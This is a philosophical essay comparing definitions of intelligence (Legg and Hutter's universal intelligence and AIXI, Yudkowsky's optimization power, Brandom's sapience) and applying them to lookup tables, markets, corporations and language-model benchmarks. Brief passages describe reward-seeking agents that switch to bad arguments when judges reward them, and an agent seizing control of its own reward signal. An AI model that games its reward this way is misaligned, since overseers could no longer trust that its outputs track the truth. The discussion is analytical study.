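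They could also include an environment in which the judges reward good reasoning, so that the agent does well by supporting its claims and withdrawing those that others refute. AIXI would learn to do this. Brandom judges speakers by their part in a practice, so he would have little ground for denying AIXI the standing of a speaker as long as it continued. If the judges started rewarding bad arguments, AIXI would switch to those, and its hearers would have to decide whether it had been making claims or only collecting reward. The hearers could say that the judges were now rewarding the wrong things. The agent–environment framework has no equivalent of that criticism, because the reward defines success.

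### Putting the speaker's goals into the reward

The best reply is that the honest speaker achieved her goal of reporting accurately, but the reward didn't count accuracy. If each accurate report earned a reward of 0.01, she would receive 1.00 in total. AIXI would receive the same and have no incentive to switch.

Legg and Hutter suggest how to include such goals when they discuss a different criticism, that the universe doesn't limit anyone's total reward. They say that, strictly, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and the universe itself doesn't define rewards for particular agents. In people this interpretation is internal, as when touching something hot causes pain. A more accurate framework would therefore add a separate *goal system*, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent based on that interpretation. They treat this system as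 part of the environment because that is simpler and sufficient for their purposes.

Separating it again raises the question of whose goal system to use for scoring. If every agent faces the same goal systems, the honest speaker will meet many that reward false reports, and she will still lose there. If each agent brings its own, the scores are no longer comparable, because an agent that is satisfied with anything gets full marks for doing nothing. Legg and Hutter recognise a similar danger in their own framework, which would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards and could always give itself the maximum. They compare this to taking drugs.

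Yudkowsky's definition handles the laboratory more easily because it can score each agent by that agent's own preference ordering. The honest speaker gets all of the last 50 reports right by her own standard. Random reports would do this with a probability of 1 in 2^50, so she scores 50 bits. AIXI gets at least 47 of the last 50 payments, which random reports would achieve about once in 2^36 tries, so it scores about 36 bits. The honest speaker is no longer at a disadvantage, but the calculation assumes that neither agent's preference ordering changes.

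The inferentialist asks what happens when an ordering changes. Suppose a chemist convinces the honest speaker that a different contaminant is doing more harm, so she stops testing for lead. A defender of the fixed goal system can say that the system always rewarded public health and she has only found a better means to it. If someone then gives her a reason to care about the fish in the river as well as the people who drink from it, the defender has to find a still more basic goal that covers both.

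The measure could absorb this kind of generality if someone could specify, in advance, a reward for every good revision and no bad one. Negarestani's position suggests that nobody can, because a reasoner could challenge any rule for assigning the reward. This doesn't quite follow, since a rule can be open to challenge and still survive every challenge anyone makes. If such a rule is computable, some environment in the sum rewards agents by it. But to identify that environment, people would have to judge which revisions were supported by good reasons. Υ also includes environments that reward bad revisions, and it gives them less weight only if they take longer to describe.

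### Negarestani's objection to reward

Negarestani denies that the purpose of a mind is to gain reward. Moynihan quotes *Intelligence and Spirit* to explain that having a mind involves more than the drive to "amass as much reward as possible". He connects this with taking responsibility for what we think, which on his reading requires appealing to a standard that doesn't reduce to facts about how anyone behaves. A record of the rewards the judges gave contains only such facts, so it doesn't establish whether they should have given them.

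Legg and Hutter can answer that they use reward to test agents, not to explain why agents act. A school can grade its pupils without supposing that they study for the grades. This is a good defence of testing by reward, but we learn little from the results about a pupil who doesn't care about grades. The honest speaker found out what the judges wanted and declined to provide it, but someone who never learned what they wanted would also score low.

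*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the framework to include punishments, so that scores can be negative. If the reference machine and the encoding of signals have certain symmetries, any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, whether it is brilliant at mathematics or does nothing at all. Roughly, each environment has an equally complex mirror image in which every reward becomes a punishment of the same size. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so its rewards in one cancel its punishments in the other.

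The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel also questions this use of reward, although he himself defines intelligence by goals, as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he agrees that prediction and reward are closely tied to intelligence in everyday human and animal life, but doubts that the mathematical theories are right to extend the connection so far beyond it.

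### Can induction alone make a mind?

Negarestani's more detailed criticism, in the essay *Three Nightmares of the Inductive Mind* (Glass Bead, 2017), is about prediction. He argues that no mind could consist of induction alone. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next symbol in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far and giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI applies the same idea to an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

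Negarestani starts with David Hume's problem of induction. A deductive argument guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, but the conclusion contains nothing that wasn't already in them. Predictions go beyond the evidence, so they lack this guarantee. Calling them merely probable doesn't help, because that assumes past frequencies will continue. He wants a model of mind that combines induction with deduction and *abduction*, which is reasoning from evidence to a possible explanation. But deduction adds no new content, and abduction offers no more of a guarantee than induction. Hume's problem therefore affects such a mind as much as it affects an inductive machine.

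Negarestani also uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam showing that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Suppose a program gives a probability for the next bit after any sequence of bits. At each step, an adversary runs this program and chooses a bit that the program gave a probability of one half or less. If the program gives 1 a probability of 0.7, the adversary chooses 0. The adversary can also be a program, so the resulting sequence is computable, but the first program never learns to predict it.

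Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures such failures by the predictor's loss, which is −log₂ p bits when it gave probability p to the bit that occurred. Against this adversary, the predictor loses at least 1 bit every round. Another program that generates the same sequence would lose none, so after 1,000 rounds the predictor is at least 1,000 bits behind.

An average of all computable predictors, weighted by how well each has done so far, would avoid this. It never falls more than −log₂ w bits behind a predictor whose initial weight is w. For a predictor that starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence. But no program can compute this average. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by admitting a wider class of predictors, including some that programs can only approximate. Sterkenburg concludes from a more general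 version of Putnam's argument that this attempt fails too.

Negarestani is therefore right that there can be no universal learning machine in this sense. But the argument doesn't favour his own model of mind. If a program made predictions by combining induction, deduction and abduction, the adversary could run it and defeat it in the same way. Negarestani thinks a computational account of mind is possible in principle, so this limit would apply to his own AGI.

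Negarestani makes a similar argument from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. These imply that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some of its sentences, and cannot prove its own consistency. He thinks a model with several methods could have avoided the problem. But the theorems would also apply to those methods combined if they proved enough arithmetic without contradiction and a program could list everything they prove.

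Negarestani's objection to simplicity is more successful. Advocates of Solomonoff induction argue that it justifies Occam's razor, because predictors that prefer short programs are reliable. Negarestani replies that this argument is circular. It shows only that predictors that assume a computable source are reliable if the data have one. Sterkenburg also criticizes the claim that this provides a foundation for Occam's razor. The objection leaves Υ intact as a definition, because the weights in Υ only specify how much each environment counts. But it undercuts Legg and Hutter's remark that these weights "essentially solve" long-standing philosophical problems about induction.

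Negarestani also accuses his opponents, including Hutter, of equating general intelligence with compression. The two are connected through prediction, because a system that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Entrants for the Hutter Prize originally had to compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. According to Legg and Hutter, the best programs in 2007 could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, compared with about 1 bit for people, who can draw on their knowledge of the world.

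Legg and Hutter give reasons not to equate compression with intelligence. A young child knows a lot about dealing with the world that wouldn't help in compressing an encyclopedia. They also prefer tests in which the agent acts, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Negarestani would rather define general intelligence by the selective use of compression. But an agent that chooses well when to compress already scores higher on Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure, to the extent that those choices bring it more reward.

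His best point, about what an inductive machine has to take for granted, draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they give different predictions for emeralds first observed in 2051. "Grue" sounds more complicated only to people who grew up with "green". Goodman's answer was that people rely on "green" because they have used it in past predictions.

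In Solomonoff induction, the reference machine takes the place of this shared vocabulary. If "grue" is one of the machine's basic instructions, the rule about grue emeralds may have the shorter program. A system that only predicts will make some mistakes after 2050 and then recover, but an AIXI with an unsuitable machine may never correct itself. Leike and Hutter's AIXI with a dogmatic prior did worse than random guessing. A reasoner that could question its starting assumptions might have done better, so this failure of openness also reduces performance.

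AIXI also can't treat its own history as mistaken. Negarestani recalls Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, with people who "remember" an unreal past. No evidence could refute this, but people can still check a particular memory against a diary or another witness and decide that it was wrong. AIXI can allow for observations that give a misleading picture of the world, but not for errors in its record of those observations, because it calculates everything from that record.

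### Does sapience bring high performance?

Legg and Hutter's measure might instead absorb the definition based on sapience, if being sapient brought success across many environments. But Legg and Hutter doubt that people, the standard example of sapient beings, would score especially high on their measure.

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test provides a little evidence on how people handle puzzles of this kind. They continue sequences of letters or fill gaps in them, and he grades each item by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. An easy item is "a, d, g, j", which continues with m. A harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g. It interleaves two sequences, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping every second letter. Legg and Hutter call the human results "intuitively reasonable". The test shows that people can answer questions graded this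 way, but their answers never change what they see next, so it doesn't show how they would compare with learning algorithms in environments where they have to act.

Υ gives the most weight to environments that are very short programs, which are unlikely to contain anyone to talk to. A sapient agent in one of them couldn't ask anyone for reasons or take anyone's word for anything. It would have to rely on spotting patterns, and a learning algorithm with no language might do that just as well.

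Giving reasons is more useful where there are other speakers. Twenty chemists who question one another's results will probably find a faulty instrument sooner than twenty who work alone, and each can use the others' findings without repeating the tests. But the benefit depends on the chemists being good at chemistry, since twenty astrologers could question one another's horoscopes for years without predicting the future any better. Υ scores each agent separately, so it would count the chemists' joint success as the group's only if someone treated the group as one agent.

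Sapience may require a minimum of practical competence. According to Moynihan, *Intelligence and Spirit* follows the education of Kanzi, an imaginary infant AI. Negarestani first gives Kanzi basic abilities for dealing with its surroundings, and only later the ability to use language and take responsibility for what it says. A speaker must be able to notice and remember things to make claims about them. But small children can do this, so having these abilities doesn't guarantee a high score on a universal intelligence measure.

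Negarestani does expect more than this minimum from an artificial general intelligence (AGI). *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI* takes AGI to have at least all the capacities of a human agent, so it should be able to do whatever people can do with those capacities. But this follows from including human capacities in the definition. Being open to challenge wouldn't by itself give a machine any of them.

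Openness can also make an agent less successful. An agent that stops to consider whether a task is worth doing may receive no reward in the meantime, and if it decides the task is worthless, it may give up a reward that a less thoughtful agent would have collected.

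## How do the definitions rank the same systems?

Being open to reasons can reduce an agent's reward, so the definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same behaviour. The table applies them to nine systems. "Stated" marks a verdict that Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky or Brandom gave, and "inferred" marks one that follows from their definitions.

| System | Universal intelligence | Efficient cross-domain optimization | Sapience |
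|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low (inferred) | A few bits in one domain (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Deep Blue | Very low (stated) | Strong in chess, but not cross-domain (stated) | None (inferred) |
| Natural selection | No score until someone defines its actions and rewards (inferred) | Powerful in many domains, but inefficient (stated) | None (inferred) |
| Giant look-up table | High if it performs well in many environments (stated) | Small targets at enormous cost (inferred) | Disputed (inferred) |
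| AIXI | The maximum (stated) | Powerful, but needs unlimited computation (inferred) | None on the strength of its score (inferred) |
| Market | No score until someone defines its actions and rewards (inferred) | Moves resources, but by a shifting ordering (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Corporation | Depends on where its boundary lies (inferred) | Powerful, with the same boundary problem (inferred) | Its own commitments, its members' abilities (inferred) |
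| Parrot | Low, but probably above Deep Blue (inferred) | Not cross-domain (stated of non-primates generally) | None (stated) |
| Adult speaker | Unknown (stated) | Cross-domain (stated) | Sapient (stated) |

A thermostat that keeps a room within one particular degree scores 4 bits if the temperature would otherwise fall anywhere in a 16-degree range with equal probability. But it can't learn to do anything else, and it produces no statement about the temperature.

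The parrot scores higher under Υ than one would expect from its single squawk. A live parrot can learn which actions bring food, so it could probably do well in many simple environments where Deep Blue would fail.

Someone could apply Legg and Hutter's measure to natural selection by treating mutations as its actions and surviving offspring as its reward. Natural selection would then lose reward by learning slowly. Legg and Hutter note that their measure reflects how quickly an agent learns from its data. They also warn against using reproduction to test animals' intelligence, since by that standard bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

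### Block's look-up table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes his machine in enough detail to show that it is logically possible. Block starts with every exchange that people could type in an hour, which is a finite number because English has a finite number of words. Programmers pick out every exchange in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next line. After the judge's next remark, it finds conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for an hour.

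Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, the twentieth reply alone would need 10^60 entries, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. But Block is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, so his counterexample only has to be possible in principle. The machine has this capacity, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

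Block defends this verdict with the story of Jones, who seems to be a chess genius because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that a performance that only relays someone else's intelligence is misleading evidence about the performer. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block doesn't require a thinker to work the way people do. He would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information quite differently, and he would credit a machine with its own intelligence if its designers had equipped it to learn and solve problems.

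Legg and Hutter accept even a giant lookup table as intelligent if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Block's original machine would not qualify because, like Deep Blue, it does one complicated thing and would fail at most others. But Block extends the idea to a robot. If the robot's senses can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of inputs.

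A lookup table could even come close to the top of Legg and Hutter's ranking. Suppose each round allows only a finite number of signals, and a table lists AIXI's action after every possible history of the first m rounds. Total reward is capped, so the reward AIXI can expect after round m shrinks towards zero as m grows, and so does the gap between the table's score and AIXI's. A large enough table would therefore outscore any agent whose score is even a millionth below AIXI's. Compiling the table would require the same impossible calculations as AIXI, but the score doesn't depend on how a table was made.

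Block uses "intelligent" in a different sense from Legg and Hutter, so this result is less of a problem than it looks. He means having thought or reason at all, and says he doesn't mean the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Someone can therefore consistently hold that a lookup table would outperform every human and that it wouldn't be thinking.

Yudkowsky's definition gives yet another result, because the replies in Block's table hit small targets but the table uses so much storage that its efficiency is negligible. It is also unclear who deserves credit for the bits of optimization. A reader of *Optimization* asked Yudkowsky whether, if he created a friendly AI, he would count as an equally powerful optimization process. The case for crediting the makers is stronger for Block's table than for Deep Blue, because the table's programmers chose every reply in advance,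 whereas Deep Blue computed its own moves.

### What an inferentialist must answer

Block's machine is the hardest case for an inferentialist, because it can make every move in Brandom's game. It can report that a swatch is red, be told that the bulb is tinted, and withdraw the report. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (Sarkar, 2018) sorts systems into three levels taken from Brandom. Simple performers only respond reliably, rational beings also give and ask for reasons, and logical beings can put their inferences into words. Sarkar places a machine that only passes a conversation test at the middle level and reserves understanding for the top one. But the stored replies of Block's machine include logical words such as "if" and "not", so it would reach the top level if judged by its words alone.

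An inferentialist could accept this and call the table sapient. That would preserve the idea that sapience depends on taking part in a practice, whatever the mechanism. But the parrot would then differ from the human reporter only in having too few recorded responses.

A better answer depends on whom the table's words commit. Suppose it outputs a promise to return a book. The promise doesn't commit the programmers, who were working out what Aunt Bertha would say, as a novelist does for a character. It doesn't seem to commit the table either, because the table would have produced any other line stored in that place. If a programmer had entered "Copper doesn't conduct electricity", nothing in the machine would have checked this against its remarks about copper wire. A speaker who learned something false from her teachers can notice that it conflicts with other things she believes and correct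 it, but the table corrects itself only where a programmer has already written the correction.

Scorekeeping allows for this kind of discovery. B stopped relying on A's report when he noticed the tinted bulb, and a judge who learns how the table works can likewise stop treating its replies as claims. However, the table behaves the same way before and after the judge finds out, so the verdict now depends on how it produces that behaviour. Accepting this means accepting Block's main thesis, which he calls *psychologism*, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. Brandom's followers can probably accept this much, because it excludes one way of producing replies without requiring any particular mechanism, so Block's Martians would still qualify.

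### AIXI and unlimited computation

AIXI scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it needs unlimited computation, which Yudkowsky would count against it. If intelligence is the result divided by the computation used, AIXI scores zero, because its result is finite and its computation is unlimited. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition, but they call getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation a key goal of AI research.

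AIXI's score does not make it a speaker. Sarkar tries to address this by linking Brandom's game to reinforcement learning. He treats each pair of a state and the action an agent takes in it as a move in the game, and he treats the transitions the environment allows between states as the consequences to which a move commits a player.

This confuses what happens after an action with what an agent owes because of it. In Sarkar's example, someone who signs a job offer is committed to arriving at nine. She is still committed when she oversleeps and the predicted transition doesn't occur. AIXI could predict how often she will be late and how her employer will respond, but it would still need to treat the contract as binding on her, which is different from predicting that breaking it will have bad consequences.

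### Markets

Legg and Hutter apply their measure to any system that can receive and generate information to achieve goals. A wheat market receives bids and generates prices, but its buyers want low prices and its sellers want high ones, and neither goal belongs to the market itself.

Someone could turn a market into an agent by adding a rule that picks the action with the highest share price. Before each round of a test, traders could buy shares that pay out according to the reward each action would bring. If shares in "up" cost 60 cents and shares in "down" cost 45, the system chooses "up". This system has actions and a reward, so it has a universal intelligence score. But the score measures the market and the rule together, and it would change if better-informed traders joined.

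Yudkowsky's definition needs only a preference ordering, and a market has a good candidate for a single afternoon. Its goods go to whoever will pay the most for them. Suppose Ann would sell her concert ticket for $20 or more, and Ben would pay up to $50. They trade at $35 and are both better off. If Ben had lost his job and could spend only $15, Ann would keep the ticket, even though he wanted to hear the concert just as much. The market's ordering therefore depends on who has money, and trading changes who has money.

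In a comment on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky says that most things worth describing as optimizers have preferences that last longer than the intervals between our observations. A market meets this condition over short periods, when wealth changes little. Over decades, an observer would have to keep revising the market's preference ordering, which would predict less and less of its behavior. The market may still move enormous amounts of resources, but to call this optimization, we have to say what the market is optimizing.

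Inferentialists can give a firmer verdict, which is that a market makes no claims. Journalists write that the market "expects" a cut in interest rates when the prices of certain contracts imply a 70 per cent chance of one. If the cut doesn't come, some traders lose money, but the market has nothing to retract. An analyst who published the same forecast would have to explain what went wrong. People who criticise a price as too high are making their own claims about what the thing is worth.

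### Scoring a corporation

Corporations look more like agents. Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are artificial intelligent beings that already share the planet with people, and that people need to settle their rights and responsibilities. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes a similar case in Yudkowsky's terms, arguing that economists regularly model organizations as having preferences and that organizations have a great deal of optimization power. According to the post, however, the AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser thought organizations were less versatile than individual people.

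How well a corporation does depends on whether people can divide up the work. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from a reference site on AI alignment, rates corporations as superhuman at tasks that many people can do in parallel, and as comparable to a very able human, at best, at the rest. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* reaches a similar view using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories. Corporations come closest to his "collective superintelligence", although he reserves that term for systems far more powerful than any present human group. Both articles compare a corporation with one person, which is easier than giving it a score.

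Scoring an organization requires deciding what counts as part of it. A company taking Legg and Veness's test could pass each environment to its best analyst, hire a consultant or buy a learning program. If all of these count as part of the company, its score largely reflects its budget. If only employees count, the score could fall when the company moves its analysts onto freelance contracts, even though the same people do the same work. The forum post includes an organization's computers as well as its people, which is reasonable, but other boundaries are possible.

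The same problem came up in the discussion of *Optimization*. A reader imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, running the same software, with only one having enough energy to get itself out. Because they differ greatly in what they can achieve, he asked whether the energy is part of the optimization process. Similarly, if two companies have equally able staff but one has ten times the capital, an observer has to decide whether the capital is part of the optimizer or a resource it uses. Yudkowsky's word "process" allows for many contributors to one result but doesn't specify which of them belong to the optimizer.

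A corporation's ordering can also be hard to identify. Suppose an oil company announces that safety comes before output, but pays its managers for each barrel produced. If an ordering that puts output first predicts the company's decisions better, Yudkowsky's method would attribute that ordering to it. An inferentialist would hold the company to its announcement. Residents near the refinery can quote the announcement after an accident and demand an explanation, even if it never influenced a decision.

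A system may have no consistent preference ordering. Suppose one director ranks three projects A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three directors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A board that always followed the majority could keep switching projects indefinitely, and Yudkowsky doesn't count cycling as optimization. But some apparent cycles don't reflect inconsistent preferences. A commenter on his post pointed out that a prisoner who can choose food, water or a book every few hours won't choose the same thing each time. A company that expands, cuts costs and then expands again may likewise be responding to changed needs.

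### Does a corporation borrow its members' sapience?

A corporation signs contracts and makes statements, and others hold it to them, whatever its score. An inferentialist has to decide whether these commitments belong to the corporation or only to the people who speak for it. Christian List and Philip Pettit offer the most developed argument that a group can be an agent in its own right in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them, and a suitably organized group can meet these conditions.

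Their main argument concerns what happens when a group votes on connected questions. For example, a heater company's policy is to recall its heaters if a part is faulty and that kind of fault would be dangerous. Its three directors vote as follows.

| | The part is faulty | Such a fault would be dangerous | Recall the heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
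| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers conflict with the policy. If the company publishes them all, a customer can fairly ask why it won't recall heaters it considers both faulty and dangerous. To defend its position, the board has to overrule the majority on at least one question. For example, it could let the first two votes settle the third and recall the heaters, even though two of the three directors oppose a recall. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can't always be a simple summary of its members' attitudes.

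This fits Brandom's account closely. The customer's score for the company differs from the score for any director. The company is committed to the recall, and the second director is not. She could explain the decision to the press on the company's behalf and say at home that she thinks it is wrong without contradicting herself.

Having attitudes is not enough for sapience. One of List and Pettit's examples of a simple agent is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, and nobody asks it for reasons. For them, being a person is a further status, held by agents that can take on obligations under shared conventions, such as those of contract law. A corporation can do this. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively concludes that corporations and AI systems could, under certain conditions, reason about norms and bear responsibility for what they do.

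The objection is that people do all of a corporation's reasoning. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because an intelligent person is speaking at the other end. A corporation might be like a radio with many people speaking into it. The comparison suits a shell company whose only director signs whatever the owner sends him, but not the heater company, because no single person holds all the views it defends in public.

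But when the customer points out the conflict, a director is the one who understands what she means. Human speakers also depend on parts, but a neuron doesn't understand the customer's question, whereas a director does. If everyone left, the contracts would remain in the filing cabinet, but the company couldn't tell that two of them were incompatible. A well-organized corporation is probably best described as having commitments of its own but relying on its people for the abilities it needs to honour them.

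*Do group agents have free will?* (2025) notes that people commonly hold corporations, courts and states responsible, and that many think responsibility requires free will. The fullest earlier defence of corporate free will, by Hess, relies partly on responsiveness to reasons. A company that recalls its heaters because of a test report shows some of this responsiveness. But this example doesn't answer Brandom's question of whether sapience is possible without sentience, because sentient people read the report.

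### Changing one thing at a time

To see why the definitions disagree, suppose an engineer replaces the giant look-up table with a short program that gives exactly the same replies. Universal intelligence stays the same, so Legg and Hutter's measure cannot distinguish a system that reasons from one that retrieves stored replies. Yudkowsky would rate the program far above the table because it achieves the same results with fewer resources. An inferentialist would want to know whether the program works out what follows from its claims.

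Suppose the heater company replaces its entire staff with people who know nothing about heaters. Its performance collapses, but it still owes its customers the recall. Sapience depends on abilities as well as standing, so the company would no longer count as sapient if the new staff couldn't follow an argument. As long as they can, it still counts as sapient under the inferentialist definition. A customer can learn from this whom to hold to the promise, but not whether the heaters will be safe.

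Yudkowsky's definition covers both natural selection and companies because it lets the observer choose the system's boundary and infer its preference ordering. This works well when the ordering is stable, as in chess, but badly for a market, where the ordering shifts as wealth changes hands.

The three definitions agree most at the bottom of the scale, where the thermostat has little or no intelligence under all of them. None of the nine systems ranks securely at the top under all three. The adult speaker comes closest, but Legg and Hutter don't know how she would score.

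## Where do current language models stand under each definition?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of a language model's universal intelligence, and nobody knows how an adult speaker would score. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are systems that first learned to predict the next piece of text and were then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses Legg and Hutter's score to place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, but it treats the score only as a "hypothetical measure" that makes exact thresholds unnecessary.

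A language model could take Legg and Veness's test by reading each observation and reward and typing an action. But 10,000 sampled environments with 100,000 rounds each would need a billion replies, which would be expensive. Shorter episodes would reduce the cost but put more weight on how fast an agent learns. Someone would also have to tell the model to seek reward, which the learning algorithms in that test do by design.

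Some theoretical work gives reason to expect a respectable score. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, training a model to predict the next symbol across many tasks implicitly trains it to make Bayesian predictions about new sequences. The model acts as if it were weighing possible sources of a sequence by how well each fits the data so far. This resembles Solomonoff induction, except that the mix of training tasks replaces the preference for short programs. Human writing differs greatly from the output of random short programs, so the skill may not carry over to the environments weighted most heavily in Υ.

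### Grading puzzles by the search they require

The closest thing to a measurement is a new version of the C-Test. In it, Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, shows twelve language models the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. He measures each item's difficulty by a quantity called Levin's Kt, which adds a program's running time to its length:

Kt = the minimum of c(p | t) + log₂ τ(p | t) over all hints p that produce the right continuation

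The reference machine here is a small language model, Qwen3-14B. Its "programs" are hints in ordinary words or pseudocode, and t is the visible part of the sequence. For each hint, c is −log₂ of the probability that the small model assigns to the hint given t. The running time τ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model uses to work out the answer. The hint "Hamlet soliloquy" was enough for one item, with a c of 37 bits. If the model used 1,024 tokens, the running time would add log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Each extra bit doubles the time that a systematic search through all possible hints might need.

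Hernández-Orallo also removes ambiguous items. The letters "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. The two rules are about equally complex, so neither answer is clearly right. Of 151 generated sequences, 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B.

The table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which each model's fitted success rate falls to two thirds and to one third. The last two columns use a different reference machine, Phi-4-reasoning.

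| Model | Two thirds (Qwen3-14B) | One third (Qwen3-14B) | Two thirds (Phi-4) | One third (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 | 190 | 125 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 182 | 128 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 | 165 | 130 | 174 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 105 | 59 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 94 | 71 | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Changing the machine moves GPT-5.6 Sol from first to third at the two-thirds mark and reverses the order of Haiku and Flash-Lite. The strongest three models are too close to rank reliably on a few dozen items, while the smallest is far behind on both machines. Only 38 items passed the checks with Phi-4, so some of the movement may come from the change of items. Like Legg and Veness's experiments, this suggests that a natural change of machine alters the details of a ranking more than its overall order.

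Difficulty in bits predicts failure well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between Kt and the models' success. Running time adds almost nothing to this, since the number of bits in the hint alone gives −0.78. Even the number of bits in the visible terms, a measure of how unusual they are under the small model, gives −0.68. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks, ability correlates with the index at 0.76.

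Kt avoids a problem with Yudkowsky's optimization power, which gives 9,999,999 bits to a program that prints 10 million identical digits. Under Kt, the same task gets the length of a very short program plus about 23 bits for running time. This is closer to what Legg wanted when he objected that a small target may be easy to find. The Kt figures are only upper bounds, though, because there may always be an undiscovered hint that gives a lower total.

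Hernández-Orallo also deliberately made the test differ from Υ. Legg and Hutter weight an environment by the length of its description. He objects that this lets simple, uninteresting environments dominate the total, so he instead grades a problem by the solution that needs the fewest resources. His items are all sequences, so an answer never affects what the model sees next. They also lean towards English and Western culture.

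Using a language model as the reference machine makes human culture part of the measure. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues try to exclude culture from SuperARC, a rival test, by using mostly binary sequences. According to Hernández-Orallo, its main finding is that language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly return the equivalent of "print the sequence", which he attributes to the narrow setting. Both results could hold, because a model can be good at finding patterns among things people write about and poor at finding them in bare strings of bits.

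### Chollet's definition and new games

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The definition takes account of a system's *priors*, meaning what it knew before it started learning, and of how much experience it then needed. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 2 million. The first is more intelligent if both began with the same priors, but its quick progress would be little evidence of intelligence if its programmers had built in the winning strategy. The definition also tries to discount the advantage that a language model trained on *Hamlet* a thousand times has in continuing the soliloquy.

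*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* describes Chollet's three kinds of generalisation. In local generalisation, a system handles new examples of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier sorts photographs it hasn't seen. Broad generalisation covers situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation covers unknown problems across an unknown range of domains.

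This is hard to apply to a language model, because its training data are so large that few people could say what they contain. Yudkowsky's definition has a similar difficulty. The same model can continue a sequence and play a game, so it works across domains. But it looks much less efficient if one counts the computation used in training as well as in replying, much as Yudkowsky counts the millions of years evolution took to produce its results.

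One solution is to keep making new tasks. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) adopts Chollet's idea of generality and uses language models to write the rules of new two-player games. The tested model then plays against agents that learned those games by reinforcement learning. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) uses 118 simple video games, written in a language that other programs can use to generate endless new games. However, it gives the model the rules and goals in words, and the model chooses each move from the current step alone. Under Υ, an agent has to discover what brings reward, and an agent that saw only the current step could not even learn to alternate between "up" and "down".

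Hernández-Orallo criticizes ARC, Chollet's own series of tests, because people designed most of its items by hand and set their difficulty by human performance, and because several versions had to be replaced once AI systems mastered them. The third version, ARC-AGI-3 (2026), is meant for systems that act, and Hernández-Orallo thinks these tests are converging on the old idea of evaluating AI with video games.

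An interactive test scores a model together with its *harness*, the software that connects the model to the task. For example, a model might solve 60 per cent of a set of new games with a standard harness and 95 per cent with one that its developer built to keep notes on earlier moves.

Both scores would be genuine, but they would belong to different agents in Legg and Hutter's sense, because the two combinations of model and harness behave differently given the same history. Bennett's warning about judging a program apart from whatever runs it also applies. The higher score is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what the whole product can do. Someone following Chollet would also ask how much of the difference came from knowledge that engineers put into the harness.

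### From a finite test to a sum over everything

Even a perfect score on such a test does not closely determine Υ unless the test includes the simplest environments, which carry most of the weight. Suppose the tested environments have a total weight of w, and all computable environments together have a total weight of W. The test fixes the tested environments' contribution to Υ exactly, but the untested environments could add anything from 0 to W − w, because total reward in each lies between 0 and 1.

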